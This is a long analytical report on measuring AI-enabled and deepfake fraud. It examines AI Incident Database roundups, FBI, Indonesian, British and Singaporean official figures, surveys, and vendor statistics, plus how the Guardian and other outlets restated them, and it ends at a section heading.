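A database that misses most frauds would still show growth correctly if it recorded the same share of them every year, such as the one in 500 in the starting case. If that share changes, the database can misstate the growth.

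The formula also treats each record as one fraud, though a single ID can cover thousands of victims. And it doesn't account for cases where a source blames AI for a scam that didn't involve it.

### Why the three shares change

The share of deepfake frauds that people recognise could rise or fall. Police and victims who have heard of voice cloning are more likely to suspect it, as the officer in the Indore play school case did, but more convincing fakes are less likely to raise suspicion.

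The share that journalists report depends partly on novelty. The Indore case made the news in January 2026 partly because police believed it was the state's first. But Atherton dates the city's other voice-cloning case, Incident 1566, to 27 November 2025. If that date is right, Incident 1566 happened first. The database gave it an ID months after the other case.

News reports also tend to feature high-profile people and companies, as Atherton noted in April 2025, although fraudsters target small local businesses too. He cited a voice-cloning scam against a game and coffee shop in Havre, Montana. A fake prime minister is usually more newsworthy than a fake supplier or nephew, so the database probably overstates how much of the fraud impersonates famous people.

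In August 2025, Atherton called news coverage "a distorting lens". He compared the Grok chatbot's antisemitic posts, which drew sustained coverage, with deepfakes that promoted the military ruler of Burkina Faso and drew little attention abroad. New incident-reporting laws are unlikely to fill such gaps for scams. According to Booth, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

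The share that editors process is the easiest to observe, because they number incidents in the order they create them. The ID ranges in successive roundups imply about 47 new incidents a month in February and March 2025, 31 a month in June and July 2025, and 49 a month in May to July 2026. The drop in the summer of 2025 doesn't show that AI did a third less harm. In June 2025, Atherton blamed the late addition of older cases partly on limited resources, and called the archive "a lagging indicator".

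### Scams in five roundups

Atherton has published two totals that look comparable. In the May 2026 roundup, scams made up 22 of 109 new incident IDs, or 20.2%. In the August 2026 roundup, they made up 27 of 148, or 18.2%. The number of scams rose by five, but their share fell by two percentage points.

The difference in shares is too small to be evidence of a change. If both batches were random samples from the same mix of incidents, a gap at least that large would appear about 70% of the time. They are not random samples, which makes the comparison even weaker.

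The categories also changed between the two posts. The May category, "synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud", included a case with no impersonation, in which misleading tourism content sent visitors to nonexistent hot springs in Tasmania. The August category added "fraud infrastructure", which brought in a network of 15,500 web domains and two software platforms for scammers. Without those three records, the August share would be 16.2%.

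Atherton put some frauds in other categories. In May, he chose the sexual abuse category for a paid scam that used a fake obscene clip of a Thai actor. In August, he chose cybersecurity for an operation that allegedly used Google's Gemini to build phishing sites. Both choices are reasonable, but he gave every ID exactly one category, so the fraud total excludes scams that he filed elsewhere.

The roundups from 2025 are even harder to use. In April, Atherton described many scams but gave no category totals. His November list of 38 deepfake incidents contains only 17 clear cases of fraudsters impersonating a real person for money. It also leaves out one of the worst frauds in the batch, in which a Los Angeles woman reportedly lost $81,000 and another $350,000 from the sale of her condo to a fake version of the actor Steve Burton.

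Because the categories change, the table applies the same rule to every list of titles. It includes an incident if the fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate a particular real person and get money. In the February 2026 batch, 22 incidents met this rule, which excludes impersonations of fake institutions and invented lovers. Some titles are ambiguous, so each total could be off by two or three.

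| IDs added | New IDs | Published fraud total | Real person impersonated for money | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | 94 | None | 26 (28%) | 13 |
| August–October 2025 | 101 | None for fraud alone | 18 (18%) | 6 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 | None | 22 (20%) | 7 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 | 22 (20.2%) | 22 (20%) | 7 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 | 27 (18.2%) | 21 (14%) | 7 |

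The original count and the recount both total 22 for February to April 2026, partly by coincidence, because the recount drops the Tasmanian hot springs incident and adds the Thai actor incident.

By this rule, the database gained impersonation scams at a roughly steady rate from August 2025 to July 2026, and at nearly twice that rate in early 2025. The drop in share from 28% to 14% is larger than chance would normally produce, but it probably has more to do with which incidents editors were adding than with a change in fraud. The early 2025 batch includes four consecutive records about fake endorsements by Singapore's leaders, three of which date from 2023 or 2024. The summer 2026 batch contains many older robotaxi accidents and chatbot cases, which lower fraud's share even if the amount of fraud stays the same.

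The count also depends on when editors combine similar scams. In November 2025, Atherton wrote that he was turning Incident 1236, the long-running "Quantum AI" investment scam, into a central record for that network. But the scam's name has continued to appear in the titles of separate incidents, including one with a fake version of the Indian author Sudha Murty and another with a fake Martin Lewis. In the same post, he described choosing whether to log another deepfake advert or wait until there are enough to call a cluster. The count would be lower if editors waited more often.

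Any trend in the roundups from 2022 to 2026 spans a change of author as well as changes in the length of the period each post covers. According to the AI Incident Database's list of blog posts, Janet Schwartz wrote or co-wrote the roundups until March 2024, and Atherton took over the next month.

### What happens when an editor searches the Balkans

In early 2026, Atherton ran concentrated searches of news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe to find incidents the database had missed. These searches had a large effect on the fraud total. Nine of the 22 scams in the May roundup come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, and seven of those nine date from 2023 or 2024.

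The oldest of the seven records is a Facebook video from December 2023 in which the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić seemed to endorse an investment platform called Immediate Matrix. Three other Croatian records involve well-known medical figures, including Alemka Markotić, whose supposed endorsement came with a false claim about a murder. The three Bulgarian records involve medical adverts that used the faces of television hosts, a physician and a playwright. All seven frauds happened well before the period the roundup covers, and they count towards it only because of when Atherton found them.

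He had good reason to search beyond English-language news, which would miss most of these cases. Scammers can use the same template in many countries, but they need the face of someone people in each country trust, and reports about a Croatian immunologist, for example, seldom appear in English. By finding such cases, the searches made the record more complete but less comparable with earlier batches.

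The next search lowered fraud's share instead. After reading about manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton worked backwards through the local coverage to see what else the database had missed. The August batch contains 15 incidents from Kosovo. Fourteen are political fakes, and one is a scam in which a fake broadcast and a fake journalist promoted a cure for joint pain. A search that started from an election was likely to find mostly political fakes.

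The two batches together have 27 records from these countries, all about fake or manipulated media. The sources may partly explain this, since fact-checkers spend much of their time on viral videos and would be less likely to write about, say, a faulty hospital alert.

Leaving out these countries' records reverses the apparent trend, and so does counting only incidents that happened during the three months each roundup covers.

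| Records included | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 | Change in scam share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new IDs | 22 of 109 (20.2%) | 27 of 148 (18.2%) | Down |
| Without Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria | 13 of 97 (13.4%) | 26 of 133 (19.5%) | Up |
| Only incidents dated within the three months | 6 of 45 (13.3%) | 11 of 56 (19.6%) | Up |

Chance could easily produce any of the three changes. The bottom row is the fairest comparison because it removes the backlog from both periods. But it relies on 17 scams in total, and later additions will change it.

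The backlog has grown as a share of each batch. About 42% of the dated incidents in the February 2026 batch happened before the period it covered, compared with 59% in May and 61% in August. The August total therefore mostly reflects incidents from before that summer.

Themed additions seem to have continued since then. On 19 September 2026, two of the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's homepage concerned police officers who used the same brand of licence-plate reader to track women they knew. A local television station had already reported one officer's arrest in October 2022. Neither entry is about fraud, so each slightly lowers fraud's share of the next batch.

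In August 2026, Atherton wrote that readers should not treat his categories as "measures of how frequently particular harms occurred". He said the same of clusters around a country or company, because they partly reflect what he had researched. The February roundup had called the batch a snapshot but included no warning this clear.

### The case for a real rise

Deepfake fraud may still have grown, and the best argument for this from the database's own records covers a longer period than the roundups do. In January 2026, Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors, mainly scammers and people spreading disinformation, had increased eightfold since 2022.

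The total number of incidents grew much more slowly, by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, reaching 2.25 times its 2022 level. The first ten months of 2025 surpassed the total for 2024. Malicious use grew far faster than the total, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Greater interest in AI among journalists would not explain these differences by itself, because it should have increased every category by a similar factor.

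A rise in deepfake fraud also has a plausible cause. Booth points out that deepfake incidents increased while the tools were quickly becoming better and easier to get. Cheaper and better tools for impersonation very likely led to at least some additional fraud. Before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the database. Since then, more incidents have been linked to deepfake video than to those three combined.

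But the eightfold figure doesn't measure how much fraud grew. Atherton told Booth that the overall rise in incidents was partly due to greater media scrutiny of AI. Scrutiny of deepfakes may have grown more than scrutiny of other incidents, because deepfakes became a popular subject and a reporter who has written about one fake celebrity advert knows how to recognise the next. As in the invented example, the count can rise eightfold with no increase in fraud if recognition, reporting and processing each double. Three doublings in three years would be a lot, but one or two are easy to believe, and would mean that fraud rose to between two and four times its earlier level.

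The figure also includes incidents other than scams. It relies on labels from a language model, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative has published an accuracy check of those labels for only ten incidents.

Deepfake fraud therefore probably increased between 2022 and 2025, but these records can't show by how much. They are much less informative about the year before Atherton's August 2026 post, when the number of impersonation scams added to the database each month barely changed.

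The same difficulty affects a newer archive, *AI Hacking Incidents*, whose counts rise more steeply. It lists cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 by 17 November 2026. Its compilers caution that the counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

They also grade each case by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved. Of the 289 attacks, they grade 146 as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Grading deepfake scams in a similar way would let readers check whether growth came from well-documented cases or from suspicions like the one in Indore. It wouldn't correct for changes in what journalists choose to report.

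### Measuring incidents against all AI news

Another way to allow for media attention is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. The OECD's AI incidents monitor can show incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news. It automatically gathers articles from a service called Event Registry and groups those about the same event. By mid-September 2026, it had about 17,600 incidents and hazards (potential harms).

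The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The number of incidents can rise while their share of the AI events in the news falls. In an invented example, the news covers 10,000 AI events in one year, of which 500 are incidents, and 20,000 the next year, of which 800 are incidents. Incidents have risen by 60%, but their share has fallen from 5% to 4%.

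The main advantage of this measure is that the percentage stays the same if journalists double their coverage of everything to do with AI. However, it falls when companies release more products or politicians hold more hearings, even if people suffer just as much harm. Neither a falling share nor a rising count is therefore evidence of a change in how dangerous AI is.

The OECD's comparison helps only a little with deepfake fraud because it covers all kinds of incidents. Fraud could be growing as a share of AI news while other incidents shrink. A more useful denominator would be news about fraud in general. If deepfake scams took up more of that coverage each year, that would suggest that fraudsters were switching to AI, or at least that journalists thought they were.

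The monitor's one advantage over Atherton's batches is that software gathers the news continuously, so the results don't depend on whether an editor spent a few months on one kind of source, such as Croatian fact-checks. Both still miss scams that no outlet reports.

### Methods from disease surveillance

Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem when judging whether an outbreak is growing. Many people with flu never see a doctor, many doctors don't test for it, and some positive results arrive late. Mylius, who built the MIT tracker, told Booth that he was working on a framework that uses disease surveillance techniques to interpret incident reports. His partners are the AI Incident Database and the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact.

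Several standard techniques would suit deepfake fraud. The simplest is a fixed case definition, which would keep categories the same from one roundup to the next. Another is sentinel surveillance, in which researchers follow a small, constant set of clinics instead of whichever ones send in data. An incident database could similarly search the same news outlets and fact-checkers in the same way each month. Editors could still run extra searches, as Atherton did in Kosovo, but would leave those results out of the trend.

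Epidemiologists also correct for reporting delays. If only 40% of past cases were reported by the end of the month in which they occurred, epidemiologists can divide this month's early total by 0.4 to estimate the final one. This works only when the delays are fairly regular, which they aren't when a search suddenly adds seven frauds from 2023 and 2024.

A more ambitious method, capture–recapture, estimates how many cases nobody recorded. It needs two lists of the same kind of event:

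estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

If the database has 40 deepfake frauds from one country, a bank's helpline has 50, and ten appear on both lists, the database contains 20% of the bank's cases. If it also contains 20% of all deepfake frauds in that country, its 40 cases imply a total of 200.

The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. That assumption would often fail for deepfake fraud. A bank might tell journalists about its most dramatic cases, which would then enter the database. The overlap between the lists would be too large, making the estimated total too low. The problem would be worse with two archives that both rely on news reports.

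All of these corrections need data that a list of incidents doesn't provide. Atherton has repeatedly described the database's biases in his roundups, but he doesn't estimate how many frauds go unrecognised, how many recognised frauds go unreported or how many reports he misses. Without at least rough figures for all three, nobody can estimate the number of crimes from the 22 records.

### What the records can establish

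Some claims don't depend on those shares. A single well-supported record is enough to show that fraudsters use a particular method, however many other attempts go unreported. The Norwegian bank DNB, for example, told the public that scammers had used live deepfakes of its chief executive and its finance chief in a Microsoft Teams meeting to push for a transfer of millions. According to Atherton, the bank reportedly recognised the attempt and stopped it. If the bank's account is right, fraudsters were trying to impersonate two executives at once, in real time, by January 2025.

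Detailed records can also show how a scam works, including what the victim saw, what the fraudsters asked for and how the money moved. Banks and police can use those details to warn people or design checks, even if they don't know how common the scam is.

The records can also show that fraud has reached a country, but they can't rule it out elsewhere. The Modrić video is evidence that fake celebrity investment adverts had reached Croatia by December 2023. Before Atherton's search, a reader who found few Croatian cases in the database might have assumed that Croatians had largely escaped such adverts. A country may have no records because it has no fraud or because nobody is reading its newspapers for the database.

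Finally, the records provide a minimum number of cases. The five batches in the recount contain 109 incidents in which fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate a real person for money. Some of the allegations about AI may be wrong, and two records may occasionally describe the same operation. Apart from such errors, the true number of cases is at least the number recorded, and almost certainly far higher. But this minimum rises whenever an editor adds a case, however old, so it would keep rising even if deepfake fraud were declining.

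## What do police, regulators and surveys count?

Official agencies count far more AI-related fraud than the AI Incident Database does, but their counts mostly depend on whether victims suspect AI was involved. The FBI's count is the largest, with 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 and $893 million in losses. None of these agencies has used one definition long enough to establish a trend. Britain's figures come closest, and they show reported losses rising steeply from 2023 to 2024 but only slightly after that.

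### The FBI's "AI Related" label

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) separates AI-related complaints and losses from the rest for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

"AI Related" is a *descriptor*, a label that a complaint can carry in addition to its crime type. The FBI defines it as meaning that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint only has to mention AI to qualify. The label would cover a complaint from an investor who saw a deepfake of Elon Musk, and also one from an investor who bought a worthless "AI trading program" without ever seeing a deepfake.

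The labelled complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million that the FBI received in 2025, and accounted for 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in losses. Their average loss was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the losses from labelled complaints came from one type of crime.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
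|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |

None of these rows is a count of deepfakes. The FBI's description of investment scams, for example, includes both fake videos of celebrities and chief executives and software that writes thousands of slightly different chat messages. The figure closest to the Indore play school case is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams.

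The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, and the AI-related complaints in its table add up to 13,496, so about 40% of the 22,364 are not listed under any type. The listed types do include 89% of the losses.

The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the comparison is poor evidence for it, because the same gap would appear if victims recognised every use of AI and most investment scams didn't use it.

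### Indonesia's 1,379 reports

Indonesia's financial regulator, the OJK, helps run a national anti-scam centre that opened on 22 November 2024. By the end of June 2026, the centre had received 1,379 fraud reports that showed signs of AI use, according to Purnama's (2026) report on an OJK press conference, *OJK Terima 1.379 Aduan Kasus Penipuan Berbasis AI*.

The regulator's definition is broad. Dicky Kartikoyono, the OJK official who announced the figure, said that fraudsters use AI to fake videos, photos, voices, account numbers, phone numbers and documents. According to *Per Juni 2026, IASC Terima 1.379 Laporan Penipuan Terindikasi Memanfaatkan AI* (Saputra, 2026), the most common reports concerned investment fraud, especially with deepfakes of particular figures. Others concerned claims about trading robots, which may not use AI at all.

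The centre had recorded more than 608,000 fraud cases of all kinds by June 2026, according to the OJK, so the 1,379 AI-related reports make up about one in 440. The FBI's share is ten times as high. American fraudsters may use AI more, but with a difference that large, much of it is probably due to how the two agencies decide which cases to label AI-related.

Dicky said that the number of reports had kept rising, from 13 in late 2024 to 1,366 since then. But the first period lasted about 40 days and the second 18 months, so the monthly rate rose from about 10 to about 76. That is still a large increase, but the first figure covers the opening weeks of a new service that few people had heard of. The second figure combines 2025 with the first half of 2026, so it doesn't show whether reports were still increasing in 2026.

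Tech.az's *Artificial intelligence caused 465.6 million in losses in Indonesia* refers to more than 70,000 AI-related reports by August 2025, about 50 times the number that the regulator announced a year later. If the loss in its headline is in dollars, it is close to the 7.8 trillion rupiah that the OJK (2025) gave as the total for *all* fraud reported to the centre by 11 November 2025. Somebody seems to have taken a total for fraud in general and attributed it to AI.

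The OECD's incident monitor lists the official announcement as a single entry, *AI-Driven Financial Scams Surge in Indonesia, Over 1,300 Cases Reported* (2026). The 1,379 reports would therefore count as one event in a tally of the monitor's entries.

### Britain's small losses

The British government publishes losses instead of complaints. In December 2025, the minister Dan Jarvis told parliament how much victims had lost in cases where the report to Action Fraud, then the national reporting service, mentioned suspected AI use. The Home Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives £0.69 million for 2023, £4.55 million for 2024 and £3.74 million for the first nine months of 2025. Jarvis added that the government had no estimate of the full cost of AI-enabled fraud.

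These sums are small. At the same rate, the 2025 total would have been about £5 million, equal to about 0.6% of the £879.8 million lost to investment fraud alone, according to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026). In the United States, AI-related losses were equal to about 10% of investment losses. British fraudsters have access to the same tools and social networks, so they are unlikely to use AI so much less. More likely, British victims are less often asked about AI, or less often mention it.

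The Swedish record in the AI Incident Database supports the same conclusion. Its total of $52.5 million is roughly eight times the annualised British figure, though Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population. The Swedish total is probably too high, because it may include investors who never saw a deepfake, and the British figure is probably too low, because it leaves out victims who didn't suspect AI.

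Small totals are also volatile. The £140,000 that a Somerset man reportedly lost after seeing a fake Martin Lewis would alone make up about 3% of the British total for 2024. A few losses of that size could make a flat year look like a surge.

### Singapore's decision not to count

Singapore has some of the most detailed scam statistics anywhere, but its police do not track deepfakes. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said so in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams* (2024). He added that some complainants had alleged that scammers used deepfakes, but "the number is not high".

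By July 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs had explained in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026) that identifying AI-generated content usually takes detailed forensic work, which an investigation may not need and which may not settle the matter. The police can order a platform to restrict scam content whether or not AI produced it, so they have little practical reason to find out. Having no count is arguably better than having one based on guesses.

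Singapore's figures for scams in general are still useful, because they come from one series. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) lists 13,576 cases for the first half of 2022, and 22,853, 26,563, 19,644 and 16,821 for the same period in the next four years. The number has fallen by 37% since its peak in 2024, while tools for making deepfakes got better and cheaper. Deepfake scams may have increased while other scams fell faster, but any overall rise the tools caused was small enough for Singapore's countermeasures to offset.

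The individual categories can't be used as a deepfake count either. "Social media impersonation" scams, which sound like the fraud Atherton describes, rose by 48% to 587 cases. In two-thirds of them, the scammers wrote to the victim's contacts from a hijacked WhatsApp account, so they didn't need to fake anyone's face.

### Why victims often cannot tell

Victims may not realize that a scammer used AI. A good voice clone sounds like the person it imitates, so a victim who still believes the call was real has nothing to report. Scammers may also use AI in ways the victim can't see. The daughter of the Maltese victim, for instance, suspected that AI had written the supposed adviser's messages.

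Victims can also believe a scam used AI when it didn't. They may mistake a human mimic, a voice distorted by a bad phone line or re-edited real footage for a deepfake. Some people who have lost their savings may also find it easier to believe that advanced technology fooled them than that a stranger with a script did.

Deepfakes that victims fail to report as AI and frauds they wrongly attribute to AI can offset each other in the total. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 fraud reports, 500 of which involve a deepfake. Victims mention AI in 200 (40%) of those 500 reports, and mistakenly in 285 (3%) of the other 9,500. The agency then announces 485 cases, which is close to the true number, but most of those cases involved no deepfake.

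If a year of news stories about voice cloning raised the mistaken mentions from 3% to 6% and nothing else changed, the total would rise by 59%, to 770, with no additional deepfakes.

In the FBI's figures, 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or over mentioned AI, compared with 2.2% of all complaints and 2.7% of those from people aged 17 or under. Older victims may be slower to suspect AI, but the age groups also suffer different crimes (extortion is by far the most common type among the youngest), which could explain the pattern instead. People aged 60 or over who mentioned AI had lost an average of about $112,000.

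### What surveys ask

Surveys can reach people who never went to the police, but they rely on the same guesswork. The most widely repeated figure of 2026, that one in four American financial institutions has had a deepfake incident, comes from Tandem (2026), a company that sells compliance and training software to banks. Wilson (2026), for example, repeats it in *1 in 4 financial institutions report deepfake incidents*.

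Tandem polled 85 people during a webinar about deepfakes. It asked whether their organisation had experienced "a suspected or confirmed deepfake, voice cloning, or AI impersonation attempt". A quarter said yes, 52% said no, 21% didn't know and 2% preferred not to answer.

A quarter of the 85 respondents is about 21 people. The sample was not random, since people who attend a webinar on deepfakes are more likely to have had a reason to worry about them. Even in a random sample of that size, the margin of error would put the share anywhere from about 16% to 34%. The survey also counted individuals, so one bank could be counted twice if two colleagues responded. The question set no time limit and did not distinguish suspicions from confirmed cases, or attempts from losses.

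Tandem also defines deepfakes unusually broadly. Its explanation of the term includes written content, and it lists AI-generated phishing emails among the most common deepfake attacks on financial institutions. A bank could therefore have truthfully answered yes after receiving one email fluent enough to make it suspect AI.

Two years earlier, a Deloitte poll of executives produced nearly the same number. According to BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud is on the rise say business leaders*, 15.1% said their organisation had experienced one deepfake financial fraud incident in the past year and 10.8% said several, a total of 25.9%. The match is probably a coincidence rather than a sign that nothing changed between 2024 and 2026, because Deloitte asked about incidents of financial fraud within a year and Tandem asked about attempts at any time.

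A survey of the British public gives a far higher figure than the official data. In 2024, 28% of UK adults said an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them, according to Starling Bank research reported in Payment Expert's *Home Office Minister notes extent of AI-backed fraud threat* (2024). That would be about 15 million people, and the AI-related losses recorded by Action Fraud for the same year average about 30 pence for each of them.

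Most people who get a scam call lose nothing, and many who do lose money never report it, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who hangs up on a strange call has even less evidence that the voice was cloned than a victim who stayed on the line, so the 28% is better understood as the share of adults who think they have heard a cloned voice.

Other surveys include direct questions about change. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the software company SAS surveyed 713 anti-fraud professionals in eight regions, according to Security MEA's *Deepfake Fraud Surges as Only 7% of Organizations Are Truly Prepared*. Of these, 44% said that social engineering with deepfakes had increased significantly over two years, as The FR's *Why deepfakes are scaling faster than defenses* reports. The respondents know the field, so their answers are some evidence of an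 increase. But they may have meant different amounts by "significantly", so the answers can't be converted into a rate of growth.

### What identity-verification companies count

The largest percentages come from companies that check identities online. When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the bank may ask for a photo of a passport and a short video of the applicant's face. A verification company's software compares the two and looks for signs that the face is artificial. Each time the software flags a deepfake, the company can record a fraud attempt.

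That is a different crime from the one in the February roundup, because the fraudster is trying to deceive a bank's software rather than persuade a person to hand over their savings. A blocked attempt has no victim in the usual sense, and one fraudster can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

Deepfake fraud attempts at financial institutions rose by 2,137% in three years, according to a figure from Signicat, a European identity company, reported in FF News' *Fraud Attempts With Deepfakes Have Increased by 2137%*. The number of attempts grew to about 22 times its earlier level, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether it went from 10 to 220 or from 10,000 to 220,000.

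Such a number could arise if a company checked one million applications and flagged 100 deepfakes, then three years later had more customers, checked four million applications and flagged 2,237.

| Measure (all numbers invented) | First year | Three years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes flagged | 100 | 2,237 | 2,137% |
| Flagged per 10,000 checks | 1.0 | 5.6 | 459% |
| Actual deepfakes per 10,000 checks, if the software first caught a third and later caught all | 3.0 | 5.6 | 86% |

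The company could truthfully announce the first percentage, even though the rate of deepfakes didn't quite double. The last row still describes only the company's own customers, who may have bought the service because fraudsters were already attacking them, so it can't be applied to all banks, let alone to the public.

These figures can gain authority as people repeat them. Wilson quotes a Canadian regulator's report, which quotes Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve describing "a twentyfold increase over the last three years" in deepfake attacks in April 2025. Barr's figure may well be Signicat's, rounded, because the size and period are so close.

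### The measures side by side

The last row of the table is the recount of Atherton's February list, for comparison.

| Source | Unit | Period | What counts as AI involvement | Number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints and losses | 2025 | The complaint refers to AI | 22,364; $893 million | Includes AI as a sales pitch or writing tool |
| OJK, in Saputra | Fraud reports | November 2024 to June 2026 | Indications of AI use | 1,379 | No separate totals for 2025 and 2026 |
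| Home Office | Losses | 2023; 2024; January to September 2025 | The report mentions suspected AI | £0.69m; £4.55m; £3.74m | A few large losses can change the total |
| Singapore Police Force | Scam cases | First half of 2026 | Not recorded | 16,821 | Cannot separate deepfakes |
| Starling Bank, in Payment Expert | UK adults | 2024 survey | The respondent's own judgement | 28% | Few could know that a voice was a clone |
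| Deloitte, in BetaNews | Executives | Year before a 2024 poll | The executive's own judgement | 25.9% | Counts respondents, not incidents |
| Tandem | Staff of financial institutions | Any time up to 2026 | Suspected or confirmed | 25% of 85 | Audience of a webinar on deepfakes |
| Fraud examiners and SAS, in The FR | Anti-fraud professionals | Previous two years | The respondent's impression | 44% saw a significant rise | Measures opinions about growth |
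| Signicat, in FF News | Fraud attempts | Three years | An attempt with a deepfake | Up 2,137% | The percentage gives no starting number |
| AI Incident Database recount | Incident IDs | Added November 2025 to January 2026 | A source alleges AI use | 22 | Depends on journalists and editors |

The numbers can't be added together or averaged, because they variously count complaints, pounds, executives and blocked attempts. There is also no simple way to rank them by reliability. The FBI's count is the largest official one but uses a very loose definition, while the Singapore police have careful statistics but no figure for deepfakes.

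### Do any of them show a trend?

The British losses are the only official series here with a figure for AI in three successive years. They rose more than sixfold from 2023 to 2024. If the last quarter of 2025 resembled the first three, they rose by about 10% in 2025.

The database's own figures follow a broadly similar pattern. Malicious use grew quickly after 2022, and the number of new impersonation scams then barely changed from August 2025. But the periods only partly overlap, and the British figures are in pounds and include every kind of AI. More importantly, the two sources are not independent, because both depend on somebody recognising AI. Heavy publicity about deepfakes in 2024 could therefore have raised both sets of figures.

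The British series may also have ended, because a new service, Report Fraud, replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025. The City of London Police's first annual assessment of the new service's data includes reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, according to Sims, in *City of London Police issues inaugural Report Fraud Annual Assessment*. Anyone combining those figures with the earlier ones would need to check that the old and new forms collect information about AI in the same way.

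The FBI has only recently begun tracking complaints with an AI label. Its tables for older complainants mark the label as not captured in 2023 and 2024, so the 2026 report will be the first to allow a comparison between years.

The sources agree more about the type of fraud than about its growth. Investment scams made up 71% of the FBI's AI-related losses, were the most common type in Indonesia's reports, and accounted for 13 of the 18 scams that Atherton cited. But fake endorsements may be the easiest deepfakes to recognise, because a victim can read in the news that a celebrity such as Elon Musk endorsed nothing. Newspapers don't publish such denials when a scammer impersonates a victim's relative.

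## How did news outlets restate the analysis?

Aisha Down's Guardian article of 6 February 2026 brought Atherton's post to a wider audience and added material he had not used, including a police case from Singapore and an estimate of British fraud losses. Other outlets then rewrote the combined material. Within three days, one of them had published an article about the database's findings that presented an estimate of losses from every kind of scam in Britain as losses from "AI fraud".

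### What the Guardian took and what it added

The article's main claims have different origins, and none of them measures how much deepfake fraud there is.

| Claim in the Guardian | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud is on an "industrial scale" | The headline; the roundup has "industrial fraud stack" | Nothing; the roundup has no figure for scale |
| "More than a dozen" examples of impersonation for profit | The roundup | Examples an editor chose |
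| Frauds, scams and manipulation were the largest category in 11 of 12 months | Interview with Simon Mylius | A broader category of recorded incidents |
| A payment of nearly $500,000 in Singapore | A police case | One deepfake fraud |
| £9.4 billion in British losses | Probably a consumer survey | Scams of every kind |

"More than a dozen" is accurate and even slightly understates the count, since Atherton cites 18 scams in his fraud section. But those examples illustrate a method and can't show that fraud is happening on an industrial scale.

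Fraudsters used the face of Roger Cook, the premier of Western Australia, in a YouTube investment scam. Down called him Robert Cook, though his name is correct in the title of Incident 1261. The mistake doesn't affect the argument.

The interview with Mylius matters more because readers could mistake it for independent confirmation. His tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's records, so if the database's editors pick up deepfake scams more readily than hospital errors, both analyses will overstate the importance of fraud.

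Down also interviewed Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies AI and cybersecurity, and Jason Rebholz, a cybersecurity executive. Heiding said that the models were getting better and cheaper and that almost anyone could now use them. He thought voice cloning was already very good but deepfake video still needed to improve, and he expected the problem to get worse. These are informed opinions about the technology rather than findings from the 108 incidents, though they fit Atherton's view that a mediocre fake is often good enough.

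### The payment in Singapore

The Singapore case was a real deepfake fraud, according to the police. Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how fraudsters spent several days on one victim, the finance director of a multinational company:

1. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the company's chief financial officer contacted him on WhatsApp about a confidential restructuring. A supposed lawyer then had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.
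2. The next day, he joined a Zoom call with the chief executive and others, whom the fraudsters impersonated with deepfakes.
3. On 26 March, he transferred more than US$499,000 to a local company account that the fraudsters controlled. They moved most of it to Hong Kong.
4. On 27 March, they asked for another $1.4 million. He became suspicious and alerted his bank.

By the following day, police in Hong Kong had blocked the full amount sent there, more than $494,000, and police in Singapore had seized the rest. The $670,000 in the title is the director's whole payment in Singapore dollars. A reader told only that the director paid nearly half a million dollars would probably assume the company lost it.

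The fraud also differs from the scheme that Atherton describes, in which fraudsters show an advert to thousands of strangers and wait for replies. These fraudsters targeted one person with access to a large account, and they had to learn who worked at the company and invent a reason for secrecy. None of the 18 scams in his fraud section involves a company payment of this kind, so the case is evidence that deepfakes can support targeted fraud that takes preparation, but it provides little evidence about mass production.

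The payment wasn't part of the February batch either. The AI Incident Database's *Companies in Singapore* page lists an older record, Incident 982, about fraudsters who reportedly used deepfake video calls to impersonate executives. The incident is dated 13 March 2025, 11 days before the finance director received his first message, so it seems to concern different calls.

### £9.4 billion from a survey about all scams

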